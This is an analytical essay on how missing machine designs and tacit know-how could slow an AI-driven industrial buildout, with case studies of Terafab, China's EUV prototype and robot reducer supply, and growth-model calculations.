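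Such lessons have been useful to people in a real laboratory. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an optimiser tuned the growth of gallium oxide films, and the researchers extracted a rule from its results. A person then followed the rule without an optimiser, adjusting the temperature, the power and two gas flows one after another. After 58 runs, the films were nearly as good as the optimiser's best. A laboratory with a different machine could use such a rule more easily than a list of exact settings.

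Real experiments also need separate checks, because the best result in a long search is often partly luck. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes tuning a laser to cut up finished wafers. The researchers tested each final group of settings on a fresh production wafer, breaking 15 chips from each side to measure their strength, compared with 10 during the search.

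All these trials began with a reliable measure of success and a list of settings to vary or rules to edit. The Fogbank staff had neither. Most factories can at least test their products, and if gears from the second plant wear out sooner than those from the first, the owner can still use Intel's method of comparing the two plants stage by stage.

### Whether this is reverse engineering

AI systems would reconstruct missing know-how mainly from a working process, which reveals far more than the product does. This is mostly not reverse engineering, because the owner has the drawings and the AI would be questioning the maker's own staff.

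Recovering know-how overlaps with reverse engineering when an owner takes its own products apart. Engineers who cut open an old cup to find out how an earlier shift hardened it are using the same methods an outsider would. If the plant has closed and the staff have left, those methods and the surviving files may be all the owner has, as happened to NASA with the F-1 engine.

A builder may therefore lack some of the information it needs to copy its own plants, but it can probably obtain most of it while the original plant runs. Much of this work can happen while the second plant is being built, so it need not add to the total time. For example, a 17-day bending test hardly matters if construction takes a year. Delays are most likely to come from problems that appear only when the new equipment starts up, such as a furnace that heats less evenly than the old one.

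## Machines whose designs belong to others

A gear factory can study its own process by questioning its operators and running trials, but it can learn much less about the design of the machine that cuts the teeth. It has an operating manual, a maintenance schedule, a list of spare parts and years of logs, and may use them to run the machine better than the engineers who built it could. But it has no drawings of the spindle, no record of how the maker's fitters aligned the slides, and no source code for the controller.

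This undermines the argument's third premise, that the buildout consists of builders copying their own plants. The extent depends on how much of a plant's equipment comes from outside makers and whether they will keep supplying it.

### From a robot's joint to a mirror

A robot maker designs the arm but often buys the reducers in its joints. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers and describes a market in which Chinese firms are challenging Japanese incumbents. The reducer maker owns its gear designs and buys the machine that cuts the gears. The machine-tool builder owns the frame and spindle designs but often buys the controller, the computer that directs each motor's movement. The controller's maker writes the motion software and buys the chips.

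A chip maker may own its manufacturing process, but it designs few of the machines that carry it out. Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk's companies plan to build in Texas, has begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Many industrial controllers can use chips from older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength can print finer patterns, and only ASML sells machines that use it.

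Even ASML relies on other firms' designs. Its EUV machines have hundreds of thousands of components, and more than 800 partners contribute to them, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım*. The German firm Carl Zeiss supplies the optics. ASML spent more than 20 years developing the light source with the laser maker TRUMPF and the American company Cymer, which it bought in 2013, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Quite possibly, nobody has a complete set of manufacturing drawings for one of these machines.

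The suppliers also depend on one another. A firm that polishes mirrors needs precision machines, which need controllers, which in turn need chips. The world's firms together hold all the designs, but a builder has access only to its own.

### How much of its plant does FANUC design?

FANUC, the Japanese robot maker, has one of the closest things to a factory that copies itself. Since 2001 it has run a plant near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other FANUC robots around the clock without lights or heating, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025).

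FANUC owns more of the relevant designs than most manufacturers would. It began in numerical controls, the computers that steer machine tools, and it also designs servo motors and sells machining centres. It therefore has its own designs for the controller and motors in each robot, for the robots on the assembly line, and for some of the machines that can cut metal parts. An AI system with FANUC's files could copy much of the plant without studying any other company's products.

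It could not copy everything, though. FANUC has long bought reducers from the Japanese specialist Nabtesco, and it does not make the advanced chips in its controllers. Other companies also make the steel, and presumably many of the bearings and some of the grinding machines. Finding out exactly how much FANUC designs would require a list of every part in the robot and every machine in the plant, with the owner of each design. IMD gives no such list, but it counts a "ready-made supply chain" among the advantages of FANUC and similar firms.

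Even with those lists, the percentage of parts a firm designs itself would be a poor measure of its dependence on suppliers. Suppose FANUC designed 95 of the 100 kinds of part in a robot and bought the other five. It could replace a supplier of screws or cables within weeks, but if it lost its supplier of reducers, the robots would have no working joints until it found another source. The plant's automation does not reduce this dependence, because the assembly robots put together parts that are already finished.

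### Six ways to obtain the capability

A builder without the design of a machine can take one of six main routes.

| Route | What the builder gets | What it still lacks | Time | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the machine | A working machine, manuals and usually servicing | The means to make another | The maker's delivery time | The maker, or its government through export controls |
| License the design | Drawings or recipes, the right to use them and perhaps training | Practice, and the designs of the licensor's suppliers | About 13 months to first engines for Packard; several years for a new chip plant | The licensor or its government |
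| Acquire the maker, or form a partnership with it | In an acquisition, files, staff and a running plant; in a partnership, output or advice | Suppliers' designs, and often control in a partnership | Months or more to agree, if the owners are willing | Owners and regulators; staff may also leave |
| Compel disclosure by law | Documents that the authorities know to ask for | Unwritten know-how, and files held abroad | Potentially weeks in wartime, or years if the maker goes to court | Courts and foreign governments |
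| Make a clean-sheet design | A design that the builder owns and can change | Proof that it works | Months for a simple part, decades for some new kinds of machine | Nobody outright, though somebody's patent may cover the best solution |
| Reverse engineer | Shapes, materials and layout | Many tolerances, process settings and the source code | About 20 months for the first Tu-4, much longer for an EUV machine | Nobody, once the builder has samples, unless a court enforces patents |

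The builder learns the least by buying machines, but buying is usually the sensible choice. A firm that needs ten grinding machines gains little from learning to design them. Buying fails when a government forbids the sale or when the builder wants more machines than the maker can produce.

Buying the company that owns a design provides the most knowledge. ASML did this for its light source when it bought Cymer. But even a very rich buyer will fail if the owners won't sell or a government blocks the sale for security reasons.

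The law is of limited use for obtaining know-how. A patent already discloses how an invention works, and under some conditions a government can grant a compulsory licence, which lets others use the invention without the owner's consent. But firms tend to keep furnace settings and alignment methods as trade secrets. A wartime government can demand these too, though a firm asked to equip its own competitor could hand over every document without explaining any of them. An American court also could not easily order a German optics company to reveal how it polishes mirrors.

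A builder can also combine these routes by buying enough machines to start production, licensing a process to run on them and hiring people who have used it before. Terafab is trying something close to that.

### Terafab: bought machines and a licensed process

In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a plant that would make chips for SpaceX, Tesla and xAI. SpaceX estimated in a public notice that the plant would cost at least $55 billion, and up to $119 billion if it builds further phases (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant*, 2026).

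*Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the South Korean outlet The Elec, reports that Musk tried to buy production plants from Intel, TSMC and Micron before deciding to build, and that all three refused. If this is right, a lack of money was probably not the obstacle. Chip makers have little reason to sell plants when demand for their chips is strong.

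A partnership with TSMC has run into a dispute over who would run the fab. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive said the company was discussing the use of Terafab's capacity, but that "the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*). Musk had already ruled this out and offered TSMC a sublease on part of the building. HardverFokusz reports that TSMC would not license its technology but might help to build and maintain the plant. Under either arrangement, TSMC would keep most of its know-how to itself.

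Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, it is generally understood that Intel will license the process, but the companies have not disclosed the terms, and it is unclear whether Intel will help raise production to full volume. SpaceX's prospectus in May included no binding terms and no arrangement for who would own the intellectual property (Electrek, 2026). Intel's chief executive confirmed in October that the company was still involved.

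Terafab currently plans to buy the machines, license the main process, and hire or develop the skill to run it. *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that Tesla had recruited Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years at Intel, probably to oversee this work. The laser laboratories and Intel's own transfers suggest that hiring him is worth the money, since he can recognise problems that are not described in a licence agreement.

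The company also wants to learn by experiment. It plans to make and test about ten chips a year at a research plant in Austin, and Musk hopes to have the first working test chip in May or June 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星*. That date looks optimistic. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the plant's shell will not be complete until late 2027 and that installing the equipment will then take about six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026). The first EUV machine may therefore arrive before the building is finished.

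SemiAnalysis expects the first phase of the main plant to take 20 months to build, 17 to equip and six to reach volume production. That total of 43 months puts volume production in mid-2030, while Musk's target is the third quarter of 2028. Most of that time is for construction and installation, which Terafab would need even with perfect designs.

The earlier date is also difficult because Intel does not plan to begin high-volume production with 14A until the second half of 2028. If both firms kept to their schedules, Terafab would be copying a plant that had barely started, without the established original that Intel's Copy Exactly! method relies on for comparison. A start in 2029 or 2030 would at least give Intel time to find some of the faults first.

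A licence for Intel's 14A process would also leave a large gap in Terafab's longer-term plans, because 14A is for logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. IT之家 reports that Terafab has told suppliers it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 of them for memory chips. Terafab would have to license or develop a memory process as well, and Micron, a memory maker, is one of the firms that reportedly refused to sell it a plant.

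Even if all this succeeds, Terafab will not own the design of a lithography machine, so it will have to go back to ASML for each new plant.

### China's attempt to copy a lithography machine

China cannot buy EUV machines from ASML. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block their sale, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype. The investigation, published in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies heavily on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, so some details are hard to check.

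The team finished the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. In 2019, China launched a drive to recruit chip experts abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Recruits to the project included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names.

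According to Reuters's sources, reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Having a finished machine to study was therefore not enough, even for a state with money, laboratories and determination. The former staff knew things that no one could learn from the parts, presumably including which designs ASML had tried and abandoned. Much of what made the copy possible was know-how passed on without the owner's consent.

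The team still needed hardware, so it salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus.

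That film is likely to be more useful for recovering a design than ordinary factory video. Each recording shows a known component and the order in which people took it apart, and ends with a check on whether theyPut it back together. An AI system could compare hundreds of attempts and find the steps where people failed. The film would still not show how Zeiss polished a mirror before shipping the component.

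The prototype generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it. ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team failed to match that size, then made its machine many times larger to increase the power. It fills almost a whole factory floor.

The main weakness is the optics. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors instead of lenses, and each reflection loses some of the light. If every mirror reflects a fraction *r*, then *m* mirrors in a row pass on

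*r*ᵐ

of the light. With ten mirrors that each reflect 70 per cent, about 2.8 per cent gets through. If the copier's mirrors reflect 65 per cent, only about 1.3 per cent gets through. A difference of five percentage points, which might look minor on one mirror, would cost the machine more than half its light and slow production accordingly. The shape of each mirror has to be extraordinarily precise too, and Zeiss takes months to make one.

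Reuters's sources said that the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Those dates are nine to eleven years after the recruitment drive began. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to the first commercially available chips made on its machines, in 2019. The Chinese team may well take less time, because it knows that EUV lithography works and can see which approach ASML chose. But ASML's 18 years ended in commercial production, and a prototype that makes a few working chips in 2028 could still be years from running reliably in a factory.

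News since then has not settled the date. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no completion date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). That month, the start-up Langdao Silex said that its prototype light source produced more than 15 watts and that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. Commercial machines need about 500 watts, according to a Korea Herald report relayed by The Tribune.

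The gap is probably wider than those two figures suggest. Langdao seems to have measured its light at the plasma that produces it, while ASML measures the light after collecting and focusing it, as The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* explains. Langdao says it turns slightly more than 2 per cent of its laser's 1,000 watts into EUV light. At 2 per cent, producing 500 watts would take a 25,000-watt laser, before counting any light lost in collection. Nobody has independently confirmed Langdao's figures, and the company did not switch the device on when it displayed it at the fair.

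Experts quoted in the Korea Herald doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may publicise its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. His scepticism does not quite conflict with the 2030 target, because the target is for working chips and the experts are talking about commercial use.

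China's progress with older lithography machines suggests that output can stay low even after a prototype works. In 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer, for limited commercial use (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). But Chinese lithography output is about five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Whoever copies a machine must still recruit suppliers, train fitters and build a plant once the design works, much as the original maker did.

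### Would AI design a replacement from scratch?

One reply is that a highly capable AI system would not need to copy old machines, because it could work out what a machine has to do and design a new one from scratch, which might even be better.

This reply has a good deal in its favour. A new design can use the materials and machines the builder already has. If Tupolev had been free to do this, he could have started with aluminium that Soviet mills could roll. A new design can also avoid a scarce part altogether. Denain and Rivière describe robots that used good software to do precise work with only simple grippers, which would lessen the need for tiny reducers in the fingers. Huawei is trying to get more from its existing lithography machines by packing transistors more densely and shortening signal paths. It hopes to match the transistor density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process by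 2031.

But drawing a new machine takes only part of the time needed to produce one. A simple model of the time is

*T* = *d* + *n*(*b* + *t*) + *q*

where *d* is the design time, *n* is the number of rounds of prototypes, *b* and *t* are the time to build and test each round, and *q* is the time to qualify the final version. Qualification means showing that the machine works reliably enough for production.

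The figures in this example are invented but plausible. Human engineers need 12 weeks to design a new reducer and go through four rounds of prototypes. Each round takes four weeks to build and three to test, and qualification takes another 26 weeks, for a total of 66 weeks. Suppose an AI system finishes the design in one week and, thanks to better simulation, needs only two rounds. The total falls to 41 weeks. If it also tests many variants at once and finds a good one in the first round, the total falls to 34 weeks. The design work is then twelve times faster, but the whole project takes about half as long as before.

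A copier can measure a working sample, so it should need fewer rounds of prototypes. The new part may also need less qualification if it fits where the old one did and performs the same way. But studying the sample and matching unfamiliar materials take time. A sample also helps less as AI systems get better at design and simulation, at least where the physics is well understood. A reducer is a fairly good candidate for a clean-sheet design because it comes in several types, dozens of firms understand the principles, and a test rig can show within weeks whether the gear wears out.

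Introducing something new is much harder in a chip plant. At Terafab, for example, the first machines will use ASML's ordinary light source, although Musk has praised free-electron lasers, an unconventional way to make light for lithography. Tom's Hardware explains that a different source would require substantial changes to the manufacturing process, lengthy qualification of the equipment, and possibly new masks and new photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. That would complicate the transfer of Intel's process, because Intel developed it with conventional machines. A free-electron laser might therefore delay the plant even if it is a better light source.

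Chrysler's experience also gives some reason for caution about the reply, since the engine it designed instead of copying the Merlin never reached mass production. One case is weak evidence, and AI systems would be better than 1940s engineers at predicting how an engine will behave. But predictions are least reliable for a new design, because engineers have no earlier examples to check them against.

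An AI-directed industry could shorten qualification if the same owner made and used the machines, because no outside customer would have to be persuaded. Ordinary manufacturers cannot easily copy this. The owner could install ten untested grinders, accept that three would fail, and learn from all ten. This would be reasonable for grinders, because badly ground parts can be remelted, but expensive for a lithography machine that contaminates a month's wafers before anybody notices.

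A builder can also copy a machine and work on its own designs at the same time. Chinese scientists are working on alternative ways to generate EUV light while the Shenzhen team copies ASML's machine, according to Asia Times. Langdao's device combines the two approaches. It makes light by firing a laser at droplets of metal, as ASML's does, but uses mostly Langdao's own components. An AI system that studied a foreign machine would probably do something similar, keeping the principle, copying the parts it couldn't improve on, and redesigning those its factories couldn't make.

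### When copying is the best route left

Reverse engineering makes sense when the maker refuses to sell the machine or cannot sell enough of them, nobody with the design will license it, and designing a new machine would take longer than copying the existing one. The builder must also be able to get samples of the machine, or at least parts.

The Chinese EUV project clearly meets the first two conditions, and probably the third, given how long ASML took to develop the original. Terafab does not meet even the first, because ASML is reportedly willing to supply it. An AI company in an American ally would normally be in the same position as Terafab if it could pay and wait its turn.

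Reverse engineering is harder to judge when the maker's supply is capped than when the maker refuses to sell, because its value depends on how many machines the builder wants. Suppose a builder wants 100 machines and the maker can deliver ten a year, so buying alone would take ten years. Reverse engineering would take five years and then allow the builder to make 25 a year. If the builder buys and copies at the same time, it has 50 purchased machines after five years, then gains 35 a year and reaches 100 about a year and a half later. Copying would not speed up the first 50 machines, but the builder would have all 100 about three and a half years sooner. If the builder wanted only 40 machines, the copying project would be wasted, because purchases would supply them all in four years.

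However, the maker could use AI too. It already has the drawings, a working plant and experienced staff, so it could usually expand faster than an outsider could copy its machines. A rich customer would do better to pay for that expansion or offer a high price for a licence. Copying becomes attractive only if the maker turns down both offers, perhaps because it doubts that the demand will last, wants to keep prices high, or is forbidden by its government to accept.

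AI could also make copying harder in one respect. China's team needed former ASML employees, who had taken much of the know-how with them. If a future machine maker kept its know-how mainly in AI systems, rivals would have fewer former engineers to hire. But the maker would have to guard those systems closely, since a thief who copied one might get the drawings, the settings and the reasons for them all at once, leaving little to reverse engineer.

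## How much missing designs would slow growth

A builder that cannot buy, license or design a machine in time has to wait for it, and the faster it would otherwise have grown, the more it loses by waiting. After a three-year standstill, a manufacturer that normally grows by 3 per cent a year would be about 8 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, while one that normally doubles every year would be an eighth of the size. The main forecasts of rapid industrial growth do not estimate this loss, because they assume the designs are available.

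### Where the forecasts assume designs

Forethought reaches its estimate of about a year per doubling in two ways. The first divides the value of the physical capital in American manufacturing by the value that manufacturing adds in a year, which gives the time the capital would need to produce its own worth. Forethought's figures for 2022, $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, give about two years. Forethought then shortens this to a year or less, mainly because AI management might make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Both dollar figures were evidently meant to be in trillions, which does not change the ratio. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a table of official American data, puts the value added that year at about $2.67 trillion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a copy of the official capital accounts, lists $2.81 trillion of capital for makers of nondurable goods alone.

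The second way is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of another one. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets less than six months by similar reasoning. Forethought raises its figure to between one and two years because a growing stock of robots would need new factories too. It then lowers the figure to about a year by assuming that AI replaces the human engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Its appendix ends with a looser estimate of "a few years", so the one-year figure is a rough guess.

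Neither method includes the time needed to learn how to build the second factory. The first assumes that a new dollar of equipment will produce as much as an old one, which is true only if someone can make the same equipment again.

Binder goes into much more detail, using input-output tables from 2017 that cover 402 American industries. Economists call each industry's list of purchases a recipe, though it contains no instructions. A machine-tool maker's recipe includes the steel and electricity it buys for each dollar of output, but not how its fitters align a spindle.

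To turn the tables into a growth rate, Binder uses another of von Neumann's ideas, a model of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) sets out the condition. For every good *i*, the economy must satisfy

output*ᵢ* ≥ ρ × input*ᵢ*

and the fastest sustainable growth is the largest ρ for which this is possible. If ρ is 2 over a year, the economy doubles yearly. The good that is hardest to expand sets the limit, however quickly the others could grow. The model also requires that at least one process produces each good. A machine that the builder can use but cannot make breaks this rule, so the model in effect assumes closure, including information closure.

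On these terms, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes the time needed to build plants. His technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years for an economy that runs its plants at emergency levels and also pays for robots, computing and poorer ores. Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second.

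The calculation leaves out foreign trade, so it treats imported machines like domestic ones. Suppose a chip plant in Arizona owns a Dutch lithography machine. Binder's method groups equipment into broad classes and assigns further production of each class to the matching American industry. In effect, American toolmakers build the next lithography machine at the usual cost of American chip-making equipment.

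Some readers of Part 1 thought that chip production might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. Missing designs could create such a bottleneck, because a table with 400 rows cannot show that one firm holds the only design for a machine. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly while production of less advanced chips could still grow fast. If so, missing EUV designs would mostly limit the supply of AI computing.

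Binder's faster estimates depend more heavily on designs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he calculates that output could double every four to eight months without new technology if firms adapted their methods to cheap robot labour. Some of the savings come from leaving out things such as offices and drivers' cabs, but others would need new designs, for example for lighter machines that cost less and wear out sooner.

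He then lets the model choose among American methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for up to 97 products, because older plants used more workers and less machinery. But the 1947 table shows only what a steel mill bought, not how its crew ran it. Somebody would have to recover that knowledge, and few of those mills or workers can still be around to consult. An industry that wanted the full gain would face the Fogbank staff's problem in dozens of trades at once. The one-year estimate is safer here because it relies on methods plants were using in 2017.

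An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right for designs. An economy with access to all present methods could double yearly, but the tables cannot show whether any particular builder would have that access.

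### Illustration 1: an indispensable design arrives three years late

Suppose a builder's output doubles every year until it can't build any more plants without a machine it cannot obtain. Growth stops for three years, until the design arrives, and then output resumes doubling every year.

Without the delay, output after *t* years would be 2*ᵗ* times its starting level. With the delay it is 2*ᵗ*⁻³, which is eight times smaller at any later date. After ten years, for example, output has grown 128-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The builder does reach 1,024, in year 13. More generally, a delay of *d* years divides later output by

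2^(*d*/*D*)

where *D* is the doubling time in years. With a doubling time of two years, the same delay makes output 2.8 times smaller. With six months, it makes output 64 times smaller.

The growth rate recovers completely, because it depends on which methods the builder uses, not on when it acquired them. A simple model in Part 2 has the same property. Investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 per cent and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 per cent, but the automated sector ends up growing at the same rate in both cases.

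How serious a three-year delay is depends on the comparison. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error next to the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen, but less reassuring to a state whose rival already has the design. Binder also points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

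The illustration assumes that nothing can grow without the missing machine. The economists Jones and Tonetti build a similar idea into their model of automation, in which every task is an essential "weak link" and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. But few machines are strictly indispensable. China, for instance, has kept making chips with older equipment during its long wait for an EUV machine. If the builder can get by with a worse machine and double every two years during the wait, its later output is smaller by a factor of 2.8 instead of eight.

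The builder may also regain some of the lost time. It could put up buildings and power stations during the three years, then grow faster than usual once the machine is available, until the new equipment has caught up with the buildings. This works only if it can make the buildings and power stations without the missing machine.

### Illustration 2: robots outgrow the supply of bought reducers

A builder has no reason to recover a supplier's design while it can buy enough of the supplier's parts. Denain and Rivière provide figures for estimating how long purchased parts might be enough. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each robot in their example needs six planetary reducers and, for its larger joints, four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 robots a year.

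Going from 16,000 to 500,000 takes about five doublings:

log₂(500,000 / 16,000) ≈ 5.0

If production doubled every year, existing reducer supply would last five years. If it doubled every six months, as humanoid production recently has from a tiny base, supply would last two and a half years. Both periods start in 2025, so part of each has already passed.

Reducers are only the first component to run short. The table shows when humanoid output would reach each of Denain and Rivière's limits if it kept doubling at a steady rate.

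| Component | Humanoids a year that present supply allows | Years to reach it, doubling yearly | Years to reach it, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Torque sensors, precision encoders | 1,250,000 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Lead screws, ball screws | 2,500,000 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
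| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 |

A builder that recovered the designs for only the first two reducers would get one doubling before it ran short of strain wave gears. It would need to work on all these components at once, or persuade their makers to expand.

Expansion is more likely. Denain and Rivière think that reducer makers could raise output ten- to thirtyfold within about three years of a large jump in demand, partly because the work needs no clean rooms. A tenfold increase would allow another 3.3 doublings, which would take 3.3 years if each doubling took a year, or about 20 months if each took six months. The reducer makers already have their own designs, so this expansion would require no reverse engineering.

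The limits are generous because they assume that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid. If other customers kept half, the builder would lose one doubling. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, and the builder would then lose another 1.6 doublings. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots' help in building more robots. With that help, the suppliers might expand faster, but demand for their parts would also grow faster.

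A missing design causes no delay if the builder can recover it and build a plant before supply runs out. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. With a doubling every six months, the builder has 30 months in total. If it waited for a finished design before starting construction, it would have at least 21 months for the design in China but no more than six in the West. The hypothetical reducer project described earlier, a clean-sheet design, took 66 weeks without AI and 34 with a good deal of AI help. Either duration would fit the schedule in China but not in the West. A Western builder would have to start on the factory before the design was finished, or convert an existing car plant, which can take as little as six months.

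All of this assumes the supplier will sell. If it refuses from the start, the builder has only until its spare parts run out, instead of five years.

### Illustration 3: small gaps among 500 process steps

Missing know-how inside the builder's own plant calls for a different calculation, because the original plant can supply the answers. Suppose the plant has 500 process steps, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being documented well enough for a new plant to repeat it. The 99 per cent is invented, as nobody seems to have measured it. The chance that all 500 are adequate is

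0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent

so the first copy will almost certainly need some repairs to its instructions. The average number is 500 × 0.01 = 5. If documentation improved to 99.9 per cent per step, the chance of a complete set would rise to about 61 per cent, and the average would fall to one repair for every two plants.

If five repairs each need three weeks of trials, engineers would take three weeks to make them all at the same time, or 15 weeks to make them one after another. On a production line, 15 weeks may be more realistic, because a fault at step 40 can hide another at step 300 by spoiling every part before it gets there. Half-finished parts from the original plant would solve this, since engineers could feed them in at step 300 without waiting for the earlier steps to work.

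Later plants can reuse the repairs the builder has recorded, so the average over ten copies is half a repair per plant. Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* that a capable AI would be good at acquiring tacit knowledge, which suggests that each repair would also take less effort, at least where sensors can detect what matters.

The weakest assumption is that gaps are independent. They tend to have common causes, such as an engineer who ran a whole department and wrote little down. Suppose the 500 steps fall into ten departments of 50, and each department has a 1 per cent chance of being entirely undocumented. The average is still five missing steps, but now about 90 per cent of plants have no gaps and the rest have at least 50. If gaps were independent, a plant with 50 would be almost impossible. An owner that judged the risk from a few plants that were easy to copy could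 therefore badly underestimate it.

### Delays that return with every copy

In the first and third illustrations, the builder waits once and then has what it needs. A delay in every new plant does more harm, because it lowers the growth rate. Binder works out the effect for construction time in Part 3, and the same mathematics applies to time spent adapting a design. If output would grow at rate *r* without the delay, and each new plant stands idle for *L* years before it produces, the actual rate *g* satisfies

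*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

The rate appears on both sides because a month of waiting costs more when growth is faster.

If an economy would otherwise double every year (*r* = 0.69), a single six-month delay leaves it 1.4 times smaller than it would have been, however long it goes on growing. If every new plant is idle for six months, the doubling time rises to 1.3 years, and output is about five times smaller after ten years and about 25 times smaller after twenty. The same idle time slows a faster-growing economy proportionally more. If the economy would otherwise double every six months, its doubling time rises by more than half, to just over nine months. When the delay is much longer than the doubling time would otherwise be, making the equipment more productive hardly helps, because most of the time is spent waiting for new plants to start.

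Differences between sites could cause such a recurring delay. A bearing plant in a humid port may need different rust protection from the original in a dry valley. If each site differs in a new way, earlier repairs help only partly. However, adapting the plant adds to *L* only if the work continues after construction ends.

Miners cannot avoid the problem by copying existing mines exactly, because growth uses up the better ores. Part 1 estimates that copper ore at the margin would fall from today's average of about 0.5 per cent metal to 0.37 per cent by the time the economy had doubled, and to 0.25 per cent at five times its present size. Miners have to crush poorer ore more finely. Nickel producers are already moving from ores they can concentrate by flotation to ones that need a different process, using acid or high heat. Binder allows for the extra machinery and finds that it barely slows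 growth. He does not include the time needed to learn each new process, though much of the knowledge already exists at other firms' mines.

New product generations make some of the old repairs useless. Suppose the number of plants doubles every year, starting from one, and a new generation replaces the old every two years. The builder adds three plants in the first generation, 12 in the second and 48 in the third. If each generation needs five repairs, the average number of repairs per added plant falls from 1.7 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. The builder can also keep copying the old generation until the new one works, so problems with a new design need not interrupt growth. The builder has less choice if a supplier stops making the old equipment, or if a rival's products are so much better that nobody wants the old ones.

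Growth would slow most if a supplier sold a fixed number of parts each year and never expanded. In the second illustration, a builder that doubled its output every year until it reached 500,000 robots a year would have made about a million in all. If its supply of reducers then stayed at that level, it would make only another 500,000 robots each year, however productive its own plants were. Ignoring worn-out robots, the stock would take two years to double, then four, then eight.

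This gives the builder a strong reason to pay for one of the ways to get a supplier's design, even a slow one. A ten-year reverse-engineering project would badly delay an economy that could double every year, but exponential growth could resume once the project ended.
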